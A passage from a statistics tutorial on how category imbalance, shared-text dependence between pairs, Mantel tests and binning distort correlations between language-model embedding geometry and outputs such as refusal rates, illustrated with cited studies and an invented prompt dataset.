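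If the gap between the two groups is equally large on both measures, then by the covariance formula the group means would need to lie about 1.8 within-group standard deviations apart to turn within-group correlations of about +0.2 into an overall correlation of −0.20. With equal numbers of function and content words, the same gap would give an overall correlation of about −0.33, so balancing the groups would make the reversal worse. This calculation is rough, partly because 36 of the 500 words belong to neither group and may have affected the overall result.

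### Inflated and hidden correlations

The overall correlation can also be misleading without changing sign. Let η² be the share of a variable's variance that lies between categories. Dividing the covariance formula by the standard deviations gives

r = η_G η_O r_B + √((1 − η_G²)(1 − η_O²)) r_W

where r_B is the correlation between category means, weighted by category share, and r_W is the correlation after subtracting each category's means. If half the variance of both variables lies between categories, r_B and r_W get equal weight.

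Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, measured η² and both kinds of correlation in 15 African languages, with 600 test examples each. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The output variable was the gain in the probability of the correct answer from replacing a smaller model with a larger one. Ogunade wanted to know whether the geometry of an example's token states could predict this gain, so that a system could use the larger model only where it helps.

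Angular dispersion, which measures how widely a text's token states spread in direction, had a correlation of +0.296 with the gain overall but only +0.061 within languages. Effective rank had almost no correlation with the gain overall (−0.009) but a stronger one within languages (−0.127). Selecting measures by their overall correlation would have kept angular dispersion and discarded effective rank, even though effective rank had the stronger correlation within languages.

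At the layer with the inflated result, differences between languages accounted for 76% of the variance in angular dispersion and 12.6% of the variance in the gain. With these values, the formula gives a weight of 0.31 to r_B, the correlation between language means, and 0.46 to r_W, the correlation within languages. The within-language term contributes about 0.03 of the observed correlation of 0.296, and an r_B of about 0.87 would account for the rest.

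For effective rank, only 4% of the variance was between languages, so the weights are 0.07 for the between-language correlation and 0.92 for the within-language correlation. Even perfectly correlated language means could raise the overall correlation only to about −0.05, not to the reported −0.009, so differences between languages in average effective rank are probably not the whole explanation. The reported correlations also use ranks and control for token count, the smaller model's confidence and how finely the tokeniser splits words. The within-language analysis fitted these controls separately for each language, which could account for some of the change.

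Ogunade also reports a correlation that changes sign. It involves a different output, whether the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong (or the reverse). Effective rank correlated with this output at +0.050 overall but −0.027 within languages. The within-language correlation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested, so the result is better evidence against a positive relationship than for a negative one.

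A large η² does not by itself mean that the overall correlation is misleading. Ogunade suspected that measures with a higher η² would show more inflation. In the first set of hidden states, the rank correlation between η² and inflation was 0.917 across nine measures, but it was only 0.133 in each of the other two sets. Such a rule would be unreliable because the between-category term in the formula also depends on η_O and r_B. Even for a measure that varies greatly between languages, this term is zero if the measure's language means are uncorrelated with those of the output.

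Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Concept Search* by testing each language separately. They took facts that a model could recall in English and predicted which ones it would get wrong in another language. They based each prediction on the overlap between the model's hidden state for the English question and the directions in which its hidden states for the other language vary most. Languages with little training data might have both more overlap and more errors, but this difference between languages can't affect a ranking of facts within one language.

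In every language tested, Llama-3.2-3B was more likely to fail on facts with more overlap. Ranking facts by overlap also predicted failure better than chance in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, except for Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese training data, may represent facts directly in Chinese. However, beating chance is weak evidence, and kinds of fact can still act as categories within a language. If questions about capital cities have low overlap and are easy, they could produce the correlation even if overlap doesn't matter among them.

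### How imbalance grows among pairs

Analyzing pairs of texts makes category imbalance much worse. A category of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its share of all pairs is roughly the square of its share of texts.

| Category | Prompts | Share of prompts | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 140 | 70% | 9,730 | 49% |
| Programming | 30 | 15% | 435 | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 20 | 10% | 190 | 1.0% |
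| Computer intrusion | 10 | 5% | 45 | 0.2% |
| Two different categories | n/a | n/a | 9,500 | 48% |

The invented study has 14 times as many everyday questions as intrusion prompts. This gives it 216 times as many pairs of everyday questions as pairs of intrusion prompts, and 91% of all pairs include at least one everyday question.

Nearly half the pairs combine prompts from different categories, and these pairs are enough to produce the study's finding. Suppose every prompt has its category's average refusal rate, and cosine similarity has one value for prompts from the same category and a lower value for prompts from different ones. Similarity then predicts nothing within any category, but its correlation with the difference in refusal rate is still −0.63 over the 19,900 pairs, because pairs from the same category always have a difference of zero.

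Balancing the study at 50 prompts per category would change this correlation to −0.66 and raise the share of pairs that span two categories from 48% to 75%.

Keeping only pairs from the same category does not fully solve the problem. Everyday questions supply 94% of those pairs, so the result mostly describes everyday questions. The average similarity and the average difference in refusal rate may also vary between categories. If medical prompts are longer, and therefore more similar under mean pooling, and their refusal rates vary more, pooling medical and everyday pairs creates a new between-category part. The analyst has to subtract the average for each type of pair or analyse the categories separately. (Pairs that share a text are also not independent observations, which affects significance tests even within one category.)

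### How a large category shifts the mean and the principal components

Category imbalance can change the geometric measure itself. In the earlier example of AI-assisted stories, centring and renormalising made stories in the smaller group look more alike because the overall mean lay closer to the larger group. This effect grows as the categories become more uneven.

For example, suppose the means of two categories are a distance of 1 apart, and each text has its own variation with a squared norm of 0.5, at right angles to everything else. If the categories are the same size, two texts from the same category have a cosine of 0.33 after centring. With shares of 70% and 30%, the cosine is 0.15 in the large category and 0.49 in the small one. The small category now looks much more uniform, even though only the shares have changed.

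Principal components are the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. Variation within a category counts in proportion to the category's share of the data. In the invented study, suppose everyday questions vary along one direction with a variance of 1, while intrusion prompts vary along another with a variance of 10. The first direction contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the total variance and the second 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. An analyst who keeps only the first component keeps the variation among everyday questions and loses the much greater variation among intrusion prompts. Removing that component to reduce anisotropy would lose the variation among everyday questions and keep the variation among intrusion prompts.

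Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, studied a similar relationship in 14 language models. For each common token, Abrahao averaged the hidden states from which a model had to predict that token, then grouped these averages into ten categories. In every model, categories with more total occurrences, or mass, tended to have means closer to the overall mean. The rank correlation between mass and distance from the overall mean averaged −0.61.

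Part of this effect follows from how the overall mean is calculated. With two categories, the distance from the overall mean to the mean of a category with share p is 1 − p times the distance between the two category means, so the larger category's mean is always closer to the overall mean. Individual frequent tokens also tend to lie near the overall mean, so a category that contains many of them tends to lie near it too.

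To test how much of the correlation these effects could explain, Abrahao shuffled tokens of similar frequency between categories. This kept each category's size and approximate mass but scrambled its content. The shuffled categories still gave an average correlation of −0.44, about 70% of the original. In 13 of the 14 models, the real categories gave a more negative correlation than the average shuffle. The combined evidence for a remaining effect is moderately strong (p = 0.002), although models from the same family share a tokeniser and are not fully independent. A related finding, that the means of heavier categories point in more opposite directions, was no stronger in the real categories than in the shuffled ones.

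The shuffles show that a strong correlation can arise without meaningful categories, but they don't show that token frequency causes 70% of the correlation in the real categories. A shuffled category is a random group of tokens, and the mean of a larger random group lies closer to the overall mean because it averages over more tokens. The real categories are clusters, so this effect may be much weaker in them.

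The number of distinct tokens in a category may matter separately from how often they occur. Abrahao argues that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, penalises a category's average output vector in proportion to the number of distinct tokens in the category. In four models, categories with more distinct tokens had shorter average output vectors in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and number of categories. This held after controlling for mass, whereas the relationship with mass had no consistent sign after controlling for the number of distinct tokens. If this explanation is right, the effect is a property of the model, not an artefact of the analyst's sample. Confirming it would require training models with different amounts of weight decay, which Abrahao did not do.

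### Comparing the controls

Balanced subsampling draws the same number of texts from each category. In the invented study, this leaves ten texts per category and reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 780. It prevents everyday questions from dominating the mean embedding and the principal components. However, it discards 80% of the texts, and it reweights the between-category part of the correlation without removing it, so it is more useful for preparing the embeddings than for estimating the correlation. Averaging over many random subsamples reduces the noise from discarding texts, but not the distortion from category means.

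Subtracting each category's mean from both G and O removes the between-category part. The remaining correlation gives more weight to categories with many texts and to those in which G and O vary a lot. For pairs, the analyst subtracts the average similarity and average output difference for each type of pair. The four categories in the invented study form ten types, four within a category and six between categories.

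Lu and colleagues subtracted category means from the embeddings themselves because the angles between hidden states mostly reflected background clusters, such as prompts of the same type. Subtracting each cluster's mean made the angles more comparable and improved the predictions. But it leaves the outputs unchanged, so categories can still differ in error rate.

Centring each category also introduces an artefact that depends on the category's size. After centring, the n embeddings in a category sum to zero, so their dot products must be negative on average. If their norms are equal, their average cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), whatever the texts contain. Abrahao proves this identity to show that earlier researchers, including Abrahao, had mistaken it for a learned arrangement of categories. In the invented study, the average cosine would be −0.11 among the ten intrusion prompts and −0.007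 among the 140 everyday questions. Pooling the centred cosines from both categories would therefore reintroduce a difference between their averages.

Another option is to calculate a correlation in each category and combine the results. Ogunade converted each language's correlation, r, to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), took a weighted average of the z values, and converted that average back to a correlation. The weights were n − k − 3, where n is the number of examples in the language and k is the number of control variables. Every language had 600 examples and three control variables, so each had a weight of 594.

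When categories differ in size, the choice of weights can change the conclusion. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 among everyday questions and 0.6 in each of the other three categories. Without control variables, the weights are 137, 27, 17 and 7, and the combined correlation is 0.26. Equal weights give 0.50, but this estimate is less precise because the ten intrusion prompts count as much as the 140 everyday questions. Researchers should state the weights and report each category's correlation, since neither average shows that one category differs from the rest.

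A restricted permutation test compares the overall correlation with the correlations obtained after repeatedly shuffling outputs among texts of the same category. In the example where refusal depended only on category, every shuffle gives −0.63 again, so the test gives no evidence of a relationship within categories. An unrestricted shuffle would give correlations around zero and make −0.63 look highly significant.

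Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, applied the same principle with single prompts as categories. They sampled 150 answers to each of 200 factual prompts from ten small models. For each model and prompt, they compared the distances among correct answers with those among hallucinated answers, then repeated the comparison with shuffled labels. Hallucinated answers were more spread out. Prompt topic can't explain this, because each comparison uses answers to the same prompt, but answer length still could. The result applies only to prompts that a model sometimes answers correctly.

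Testing on held-out categories shows whether a relationship carries over to new ones. When Ogunade left out each language in turn, the within-language correlation for effective rank stayed between −0.138 and −0.117, so no single language was responsible for it. Although the correlation was stable across languages, it was too weak to be of much use in a harder test. This test trained on ten languages and used geometric measures to choose which examples from an eleventh to send to the larger model. When the system could send 60% of examples, its accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 51.9% for choosing at random and 57.7% for always using the larger model.

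### When the difference between categories is the finding

Controls that remove category means can also remove a real effect. If category affects refusal through the hidden state, a within-category correlation of zero shows only that geometry doesn't predict which prompts within a category, such as intrusion, get refused more than others.

The overall correlation isn't wrong either, but it answers a different question:

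| Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | Do G and O go together in this particular mix of texts? |
| Correlation between category means | Do categories with a higher average G have a higher average O? |
| Within-category correlation, weighted by size | Do G and O go together among texts of the same category, mainly the large ones? |
| Within-category correlation, equal weights | Do they go together in the average category? |
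| Restricted permutation | Is there any relationship beyond the category differences? |
| Test on held-out categories | Does a rule learned from some categories work in a new one? |

Lu and colleagues ranked individual facts and also compared whole kinds of fact, such as national capitals. Kinds with more overlap generally had lower accuracy in most languages. This could help a developer decide which kinds of question to test, but it doesn't show that overlap predicts errors among questions about capitals. Concluding that it does would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups.

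The categories also have to be defined independently of the embeddings. If an analyst creates them by clustering the embeddings, subtracting category means removes the main geometric differences by construction, so a weak correlation within categories is expected. Topic labels that people assigned before anyone computed the embeddings don't have this problem.

A claim about differences between categories needs many categories, not just many texts. Ogunade compared two models whose accuracy differed by 2.2 percentage points over 9,000 examples. Treating the examples as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, which seems to establish a difference. Resampling whole languages as well widened the interval to −3.5 to 8.3 points, because each model was much better than the other in some languages.

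The invented study has only four categories. Even if its claim is that categories with distinctive embeddings get more refusals, a correlation between four category means has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Adding thousands of prompts to each category would make the means more precise, but there would still be only four.

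## Why pairs that share a text are not independent observations

Counting pairs can also make a sample look much larger than it is. The 200 prompts in the invented study form 19,900 pairs, and each prompt appears in 199 of them, so one prompt with an unusual embedding can lower 199 similarities at once. This shared-item dependence doesn't bias the correlation up or down, but it makes the correlation much less certain than it would be with 19,900 independent observations.

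### How much information 19,900 pairs contain

If a quantity measured on pairs, such as the cosine, has variance σ², its average over N independent pairs has variance σ²/N. If the values for different pairs are dependent, the variance of the average is the sum of all their covariances divided by N².

Each pair has a covariance of σ² with itself. The pair AB also shares A with n − 2 other pairs and B with another n − 2, where n is the number of texts. Its covariance with each of these is cσ², where c is the correlation between pairs that share a text. If the texts are independent draws, pairs with no text in common have zero covariance. Adding everything up gives

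Var(average) = (1/N²) × N × [σ² + 2(n − 2)cσ²] = σ²/N × [1 + 2(n − 2)c]

With 200 prompts, each pair shares a prompt with 396 others. If c = 0.1, the term in brackets is 40.6, so the 19,900 pairs provide about as much information as 490 independent pairs.

The value of c can be much higher. If every prompt in the invented study has its category's average refusal rate, c is 0.39 for the difference in refusal rate, because an intrusion prompt differs greatly from almost every other prompt. The 19,900 differences are then equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. The maximum, c = 0.5, occurs when each pair's value is the sum of two numbers, one for each text, and the pairs are then equivalent to n/2 independent ones, or 100.

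### From an average to a correlation

A correlation is also an average, taken over the products of the two standardised values. The variance formula still applies, but c now describes how strongly these products correlate between pairs that share a text. If geometry and output are unrelated, it is the product of the values for the two measures:

c = c_G × c_O

With c_G = 0.25 and c_O = 0.4, c is again 0.1. The standard error of the correlation is then 1/√490, or 0.045, whereas treating the pairs as independent gives 0.007. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore only about one standard error from zero, but would appear to be seven if the pairs were treated as independent.

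Dependence between pairs that share a text therefore affects this test only if both measures have it. Since neither c_G nor c_O can exceed 0.5, their product c is at most 0.25, and the pairs are equivalent to at least n − 1 independent observations, or 199 in the invented study. When geometry and output are related, c no longer equals this product, so analysts usually estimate uncertainty by shuffling or resampling the texts.

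Biologists studying animal behaviour also faced this problem. Schnell et al. (1985) warned that ordinary significance tests are inappropriate for values computed from all possible pairs, and recommended a method that Nathan Mantel had published in 1967.

### The Mantel test

Mantel wanted to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe his procedure, which works as follows for a language model:

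1. Compute one similarity matrix from the embeddings and another from the outputs, and correlate their entries.
2. Randomly reassign the outputs among the texts and rebuild the output matrix. This moves its rows and columns together.
3. Correlate the embedding matrix with the rebuilt output matrix.
4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of correlations, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

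The first worked example, with the three texts A, B and C, gave a correlation of 0.93. Swapping the refusal rates of A and C also swaps the output similarities of AB and BC, and leaves that of AC unchanged. The three refusal rates can be assigned to the texts in six ways, and two of these, including the original, give a correlation of at least 0.93. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, so even this high correlation is no evidence of a relationship.

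Shuffling the 19,900 output similarities individually would be a mistake because it would break up the sets of 199 pairs that share a prompt, so the shuffled correlations would vary as little as if the pairs were independent.

Turning texts into pairs can also discard information. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.5 across 100 objects. The correlation between the corresponding distances averaged only 0.17, and it was the same when the original correlation was −0.5, because distances have no sign. With 25 objects, the Mantel test detected the relationship in just under half of the simulations. For normally distributed data, an ordinary correlation test on the 25 objects would detect it about 73% of the time.

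When they imposed the correlation on the distances themselves, the test detected it every time with 25 objects. However, they generated each distance separately before arranging them in a matrix, so distances that shared an object were still independent of each other. The test would probably detect a correlation less often in real embeddings. If the output is a single number per text, such as a refusal rate, predicting it directly from the embeddings is often better than comparing pairs.

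### When texts are not interchangeable

The Mantel test assumes that if geometry and output are unrelated, every assignment of outputs to texts is equally likely. Suppose the 200 prompts are actually 20 prompts in ten wordings each. The ten versions of a prompt have similar embeddings and similar refusal rates, so a chance match between embeddings and refusal rates among the 20 originals will look like a match among 200. Shuffling all 200 refusal rates individually breaks up these groups and makes such a match seem far less likely than it is. The analyst should instead keep each prompt's ten refusal rates together and shuffle the 20 sets.

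Guillot and Rousset demonstrated the problem by simulating two independent variables that each varied smoothly over a map, so that neighbouring sites had similar values. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of such datasets. With the smoothest variables, the tests gave false positives in 25–40% of datasets with 50 sites and in up to 55% with 200 sites, so more data made the problem worse.

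The partial Mantel test is meant to solve this by correlating two matrices after regressing out a third, such as geographical distance. But *Are Partial Mantel Tests Adequate?* (Raufaste and Rousset, 2001) showed by example that its p-values may not reflect the true false-positive rate. In Guillot and Rousset's simulations, the partial test did almost as badly as the simple one, and four different shuffling methods gave the same results. When Guillot and Rousset combined real elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon with a simulated variable as patchy as a parasitic infection there, the false-positive rate was 27.5%.

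Guillot and Rousset attribute the failure to the shuffling. Regressing out distance changes the statistic, but shuffling still destroys the smoothness of one variable, so the shuffled data don't resemble two unrelated smooth variables. The partial test worked when the only spatial pattern was a straight-line trend. Quilodrán and colleagues found that both tests are also valid if only one variable is smooth, but fail once both are more than slightly smooth.

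In text data, shared subject matter, authorship or conversation can have the same effect as geography. Shuffling texts only within their category helps with known groups but not with gradual changes of subject inside them. Adding a topic matrix to a partial Mantel test doesn't guarantee a valid p-value either.

### Bootstraps, text effects and held-out texts

The Mantel test gives a p-value but no margin of error, which can be estimated with a bootstrap over texts. The analyst draws 200 texts with replacement from the original 200, forms all the pairs, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Resampling pairs instead of texts would again treat the pairs as independent.

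Some draws will contain the same text twice. The analyst should leave out pairs of a text with itself, because their cosine of 1 and lack of any difference in output artificially strengthen the correlation. On average, these pairs make up 0.5% of all pairs when there are 200 texts and 5% when there are 20.

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, used the same idea to compare how 20 Wikipedia language editions describe 120 concepts. Chen ranked the concepts by the average distance between their articles' embeddings, after adjusting for how far apart each pair of languages usually is. Chen then resampled the languages 5,000 times to check whether the ranking depended on the choice of languages. "Sacrifice" and "censorship" stayed among the ten most divergent concepts in 99% of resamples, while "scripture", originally tenth, did so in 38%.

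Regression can include an effect for both members of a pair:

O_ij = βG_ij + a_i + a_j + e_ij

Here a_i and a_j capture how much texts i and j tend to differ from the other texts. The coefficient β then shows whether two texts with unusually similar embeddings also have unusually similar outputs, given what is normal for each text.

These effects can remove the influence of length without requiring the analyst to measure it. Taking the logarithm of the pooling formula gives

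ln cos ≈ −½ ln(1 + ρ/m) − ½ ln(1 + ρ/n)

This is a sum of one term for each text, so if G is the logarithm of the cosine, the text effects absorb it completely. They can also absorb a real effect, for instance if a model refuses prompts that are unlike any others. The text effects don't remove all dependence between pairs that share a text, so the standard error should still come from resampling texts.

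To support a claim about prediction, the analyst has to hold out texts. If the analyst holds out random pairs instead, almost every text in a test pair will also appear in training pairs, and a flexible model can learn the peculiarities of each text. Splitting 200 prompts into 160 for training and 40 for testing gives 12,720 training pairs and 780 test pairs. The other 6,400 pairs combine a training prompt with a test prompt, so the analyst must discard them. Schiekiera and colleagues followed this rule by splitting their vocabulary before forming pairs. The 780 test pairs still come from only 40 prompts, so the analyst also has to resample prompts to estimate the margin of error on the test result.

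### Partial RSA

Partial RSA regresses out similarity matrices for nuisance variables and measures the correlation that remains. It is essentially the partial Mantel statistic computed on ranks. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) used it to compare embeddings of Reddit posts with expert knowledge about mental health rather than with model outputs.

The study averaged the embeddings of posts from each of 28 communities, 17 about mental health and 11 controls on subjects such as fitness and personal finance. The expert matrix contained the distances between communities, based on which of 14 symptoms were characteristic of each. The controls had no symptoms, so all 187 pairs of a mental-health community and a control had the maximum distance. As a result, the expert matrix correlated at 0.71 with a "domain" matrix that recorded only whether two communities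 were of the same type.

The table shows how well the embeddings of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the expert matrix.

| Analysis | Communities | Correlation with expert matrix |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 28 | 0.703 |
| Controlling for lexical style | 28 | 0.64 |
| Controlling for domain | 28 | 0.567 |
| Controlling for topic | 28 | 0.42 |
| Mental-health communities only | 17 | 0.541 |

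The last row is the strongest evidence because differences between mental-health communities and controls cannot affect it, and Zhu and colleagues treat it as their main result. They tested significance by shuffling the community labels, moving rows and columns together. With all 28 communities included, an embedding that only separated mental health from everything else could pass this test.

The 95% confidence interval for the last row, 0.404 to 0.658, comes from resampling posts, so it reflects variation in which posts went into each community's average but not in which communities were studied. Resampling the 17 communities would probably give a wider interval.

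The result for topic is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues fitted the topic model separately in each embedding space, so controlling for topic may remove some of the geometry they wanted to test. The figures are also inconsistent. Before fine-tuning, the larger model's embeddings correlated at 0.735 with the expert matrix and 0.60 with the topic matrix. The partial correlation formula gives at least 0.53, whatever the correlation between the topic and expert matrices, but the paper reports 0.45. The controlled analyses may have used a different formula or different data. If the uncontrolled correlations are right, more of the match remains after controlling for topic than the paper reports.

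None of the nuisance matrices directly measures post length. Sentence length appears only as one of several features in the lexical-style matrix.

### Choosing a length matrix

An analyst who wants to add a length matrix has to decide what goes in it. The obvious choice is the difference in token count, but this is the wrong covariate for mean pooling. When two unrelated texts are long compared with ρ, the pooling formula is approximately

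cos ≈ 1 − (ρ/2)(1/m + 1/n)

The right covariate is therefore 1/m + 1/n. The table compares it with the difference in length, using the expected cosines for ρ = 40.

| Lengths of the two texts | Expected cosine | Difference in length | 1/m + 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 10 and 160 | 0.40 | 150 | 0.106 |
| 160 and 160 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.013 |

The difference in length is zero for both the least similar and the most similar pairs. If half the texts have 10 tokens and half have 160, length completely determines these cosines, yet the difference in length explains only 5% of their variance, while the sum 1/m + 1/n explains 95%. The logarithmic version of the formula would explain all the variance, but the analyst would have to estimate ρ.

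For other mechanisms, such as SONAR's length coordinate, the difference in length is the right choice. It can also matter for the outputs, since if a model refuses long prompts more often, the difference in refusal rate between two prompts will tend to grow with the difference in their lengths. An analysis should include both the difference and the sum of the lengths unless the analyst knows which mechanism applies.

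### Tokens, subsamples and languages

Other ways of multiplying observations cause the same problem. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tested whether three kinds of hallucination differ geometrically in GPT-2. One group of prompts was vague ("It is"), one was ambiguous ("She picked up the bat and"), and one combined technical terms in unfamiliar ways. GPT-2 generated 60 tokens from each of the 15 prompts in a group, which gave about 900 tokens per group.

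The hidden states of tokens from the same prompt resemble one another. If their correlation within a prompt is 0.1, an average over 900 tokens, with 60 from each prompt, is only as precise as an average over 900/(1 + 59 × 0.1), or about 130, independent tokens. Korun ran the experiment 20 times and tested each run both by token and by prompt, after averaging each prompt's tokens. One measure, how close a hidden state lay to the nearest cluster centre, differed significantly between ambiguous and unfamiliar prompts in 80% of runs when tested by token, but in only 5% when tested by prompt, which is the rate expected by chance.

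Korun describes this as inflating true effects by 4 to 16 times across the measures, but these figures compare how often the tests were significant, not how large the effects were. A non-significant result from 15 prompts per group also doesn't show that there is no effect.

Unfamiliar prompts led GPT-2 to choose tokens whose starting vectors had larger norms than ambiguous prompts did, and this one difference remained significant by prompt in 18 of 20 runs. Korun attributes the larger norms to rarer vocabulary. In the last layer's hidden states, unfamiliar prompts instead had the lowest norms in 19 of 20 runs, but the differences were significant in at most four. Korun takes the consistent direction as confirmation that this second effect is real. However, all 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so the consistency shows that random variation in the generated text doesn't matter much, but it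 is little evidence about whether new prompts would give the same result.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) show how overlapping subsamples can inflate significance. They fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both, and measured how the points in each set of hidden states join into clusters and loops as a distance threshold rises. From each set of 250 prompts, they drew 64 subsamples of 160, so two subsamples share about 102 prompts on average.

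Treating the 64 subsamples as independent gave p-values far below 0.05 for differences between the training objectives. An analyst could make these p-values as small as they liked by drawing more subsamples from the same prompts. Malhotra and colleagues therefore averaged the 64 results into one for each model, objective and checkpoint. The differences between objectives were then modest, with wide confidence intervals.

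Even 250 independent prompts can't establish the effect of a training objective with only one training run per objective. For three of the models, the researchers trained three runs per objective and shuffled whole runs, which gave p-values between 0.92 and 0.998. These tests covered only early training, whereas the inflated tests used the final checkpoint, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

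In Chen's study, the 20 languages form 190 pairs, and each pair shares a language with 36 others. Each concept also contributes to almost all the pairs. Chen therefore tested whether editions differ more on religion than on neutral concepts, such as colours and chemical elements, by shuffling the labels of whole concepts (30 religious and 30 neutral). This accounts for the concepts that pairs share, but not for the choice of encoder. The difference was significant with one encoder (p = 0.007 after correction for multiple tests) but not with two others (p = 0.37 and 0.76).

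One result in the paper treats language pairs as independent. Chen compared the usual distance between each pair of languages in Wikipedia articles with the distance in professionally translated sentences. The correlation was at least 0.79, with a reported p-value below 10⁻⁴¹ for 190 pairs. By the formula for correlations, those pairs could be equivalent to as few as 19 independent observations. With 19 observations, a correlation of 0.79 would still have a p-value below 0.0001, so the conclusion holds, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

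## How selecting, binning and averaging pairs changes the correlation

When pairs share texts, a correlation is less certain than it looks, but its expected size stays the same. An analyst can change its size, and even its sign, by choosing which pairs to compare, sorting them into bins, or averaging them before computing the correlation.

### How averaging enlarges a correlation

Suppose a geometric measure G and an output O, both on standard scales, have a correlation of 0.10 across 20,000 texts:

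O = 0.10G + e

Here e is noise with variance 0.99, so G explains only 1% of the variance in O. To get a clearer plot, an analyst sorts the texts by G, cuts the list into 200 bins of 100, and averages G and O in each bin. The texts in a narrow bin have nearly the same G, so averaging hardly changes it. The noise differs from text to text and mostly cancels, which reduces its variance to 0.99/100 = 0.0099. The part of O that comes from G keeps its variance of 0.01, so the correlation between the bin means is

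√(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099)) = 0.71

For a text-level correlation r and bins of m texts, the general formula is r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m).

| Grouping of the 20,000 texts | Number of groups | Expected correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sorted by G, bins of 10 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sorted by G, bins of 100 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Sorted by G, bins of 1,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
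| Random groups of 100 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging removes scatter around the regression line without moving the line, so the correlation rises but the slope stays the same. Dartmouth's teaching example *Graph of averages regression line* averages y at each of nine values of x, which raises the correlation from 0.93 to 0.99. The slope implied by the published figures hardly changes, from 11.1 to 10.7.

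Binning doesn't add evidence either. The test statistic for the correlation is about 14 for both the 20,000 texts and the 200 bins of 100 texts each.

The correlation grows only because the bins follow G. In random groups, averaging shrinks the variation in G as much as it shrinks the noise. *Describing the Pearson 𝑅 distribution of aggregate data* (Torres, 2020) simulated random groupings and found that they lower the correlation slightly on average, by about r(1 − r²)/(2(k − 1)) for k groups. With r = 0.10 and 200 groups, the average drop is less than 0.001, although a single random grouping could easily give a correlation of 0.03 or 0.17.

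### What a correlation between averages describes

The correlation of 0.71 is correct for bin means, but it is a poor guide to single texts. If G and O are normally distributed, the text with the higher G also has the higher O in 53% of random pairs of texts. For random pairs of bins, the share is 75%.

Sociologists call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how far it can differ from the correlation among individuals. Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which recorded literacy for everyone aged ten and over.

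| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlations between areas use the percentage of people in each group and the percentage who were illiterate. They are larger for divisions than for states. Robinson noted that users of such data already knew that larger areas tend to give larger correlations.

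The correlation in the second row also changes sign. Of people born abroad, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. But immigrants lived mostly in areas with low illiteracy, so illiteracy rates were lower where there were more immigrants. Grouping by state, language or prompt topic can reverse a linear relationship in this way because the groups also differ in other respects, but binning by G alone can't.

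Robinson concluded that ecological correlations can't substitute for individual ones. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, nearly agrees, arguing that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations. Random grouping is one of them, but researchers seldom have randomly formed groups.

Researchers still correlate averages, sometimes for good reasons. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) examined whether language models solve more problems when their solution outlines are more diverse. Each problem had 16 groups of responses, each with a diversity score and a success score. Pooling the groups would have mixed easy problems with hard ones, so the researchers ranked each problem's 16 groups by diversity, averaged both scores across problems at each rank, and correlated the 16 pairs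 of averages.

Averaging across problems at each rank removes differences in difficulty, since every problem contributes to every rank. It also removes most of the noise. With 100 problems and a correlation of 0.10 within each problem, the averages would have an expected correlation of about 0.7. The method can therefore show that success tends to rise with diversity, but the size of its correlation doesn't measure how well diversity predicts success on one problem. Averaging the 16-group correlations from all the problems would measure that and also control for difficulty.

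### When a bin mixes different distances

Binning by a confounder is a common way to control for it, but the groups being compared can still differ in the confounder within a wide bin. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) reports an error of this kind in an earlier version of its analysis. The study measured attention between tokens, not similarity between embeddings, but an analysis of text pairs can have the same problem.

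Xiang trained small language models that received each token's paragraph number as part of its position. Xiang tested whether a paragraph boundary between two tokens weakens the attention between them, which Xiang calls compression, or strengthens it, which is dilation. Because attention also depends on how many tokens apart they are, Xiang subtracted a linear trend in distance from log attention, then compared pairs on opposite sides of a boundary with pairs in the same paragraph. The earlier version made this comparison within wide bins, such as all distances up to 256 tokens.

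In a collection of Wikipedia articles, tokens in neighbouring paragraphs showed compression at every distance from 1 to 256, in every training run. Yet the combined estimate for those distances was +0.11, which indicates dilation. Pairs that crossed a boundary were 184.5 tokens apart on average, compared with 167.0 for pairs in the same paragraph, so the combined estimate also reflected a difference in distance. In a collection of Python code, the average distances differed by only 0.4 tokens, and the error in the combined estimate was small.

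The following invented numbers reproduce the reversal with just two distances:

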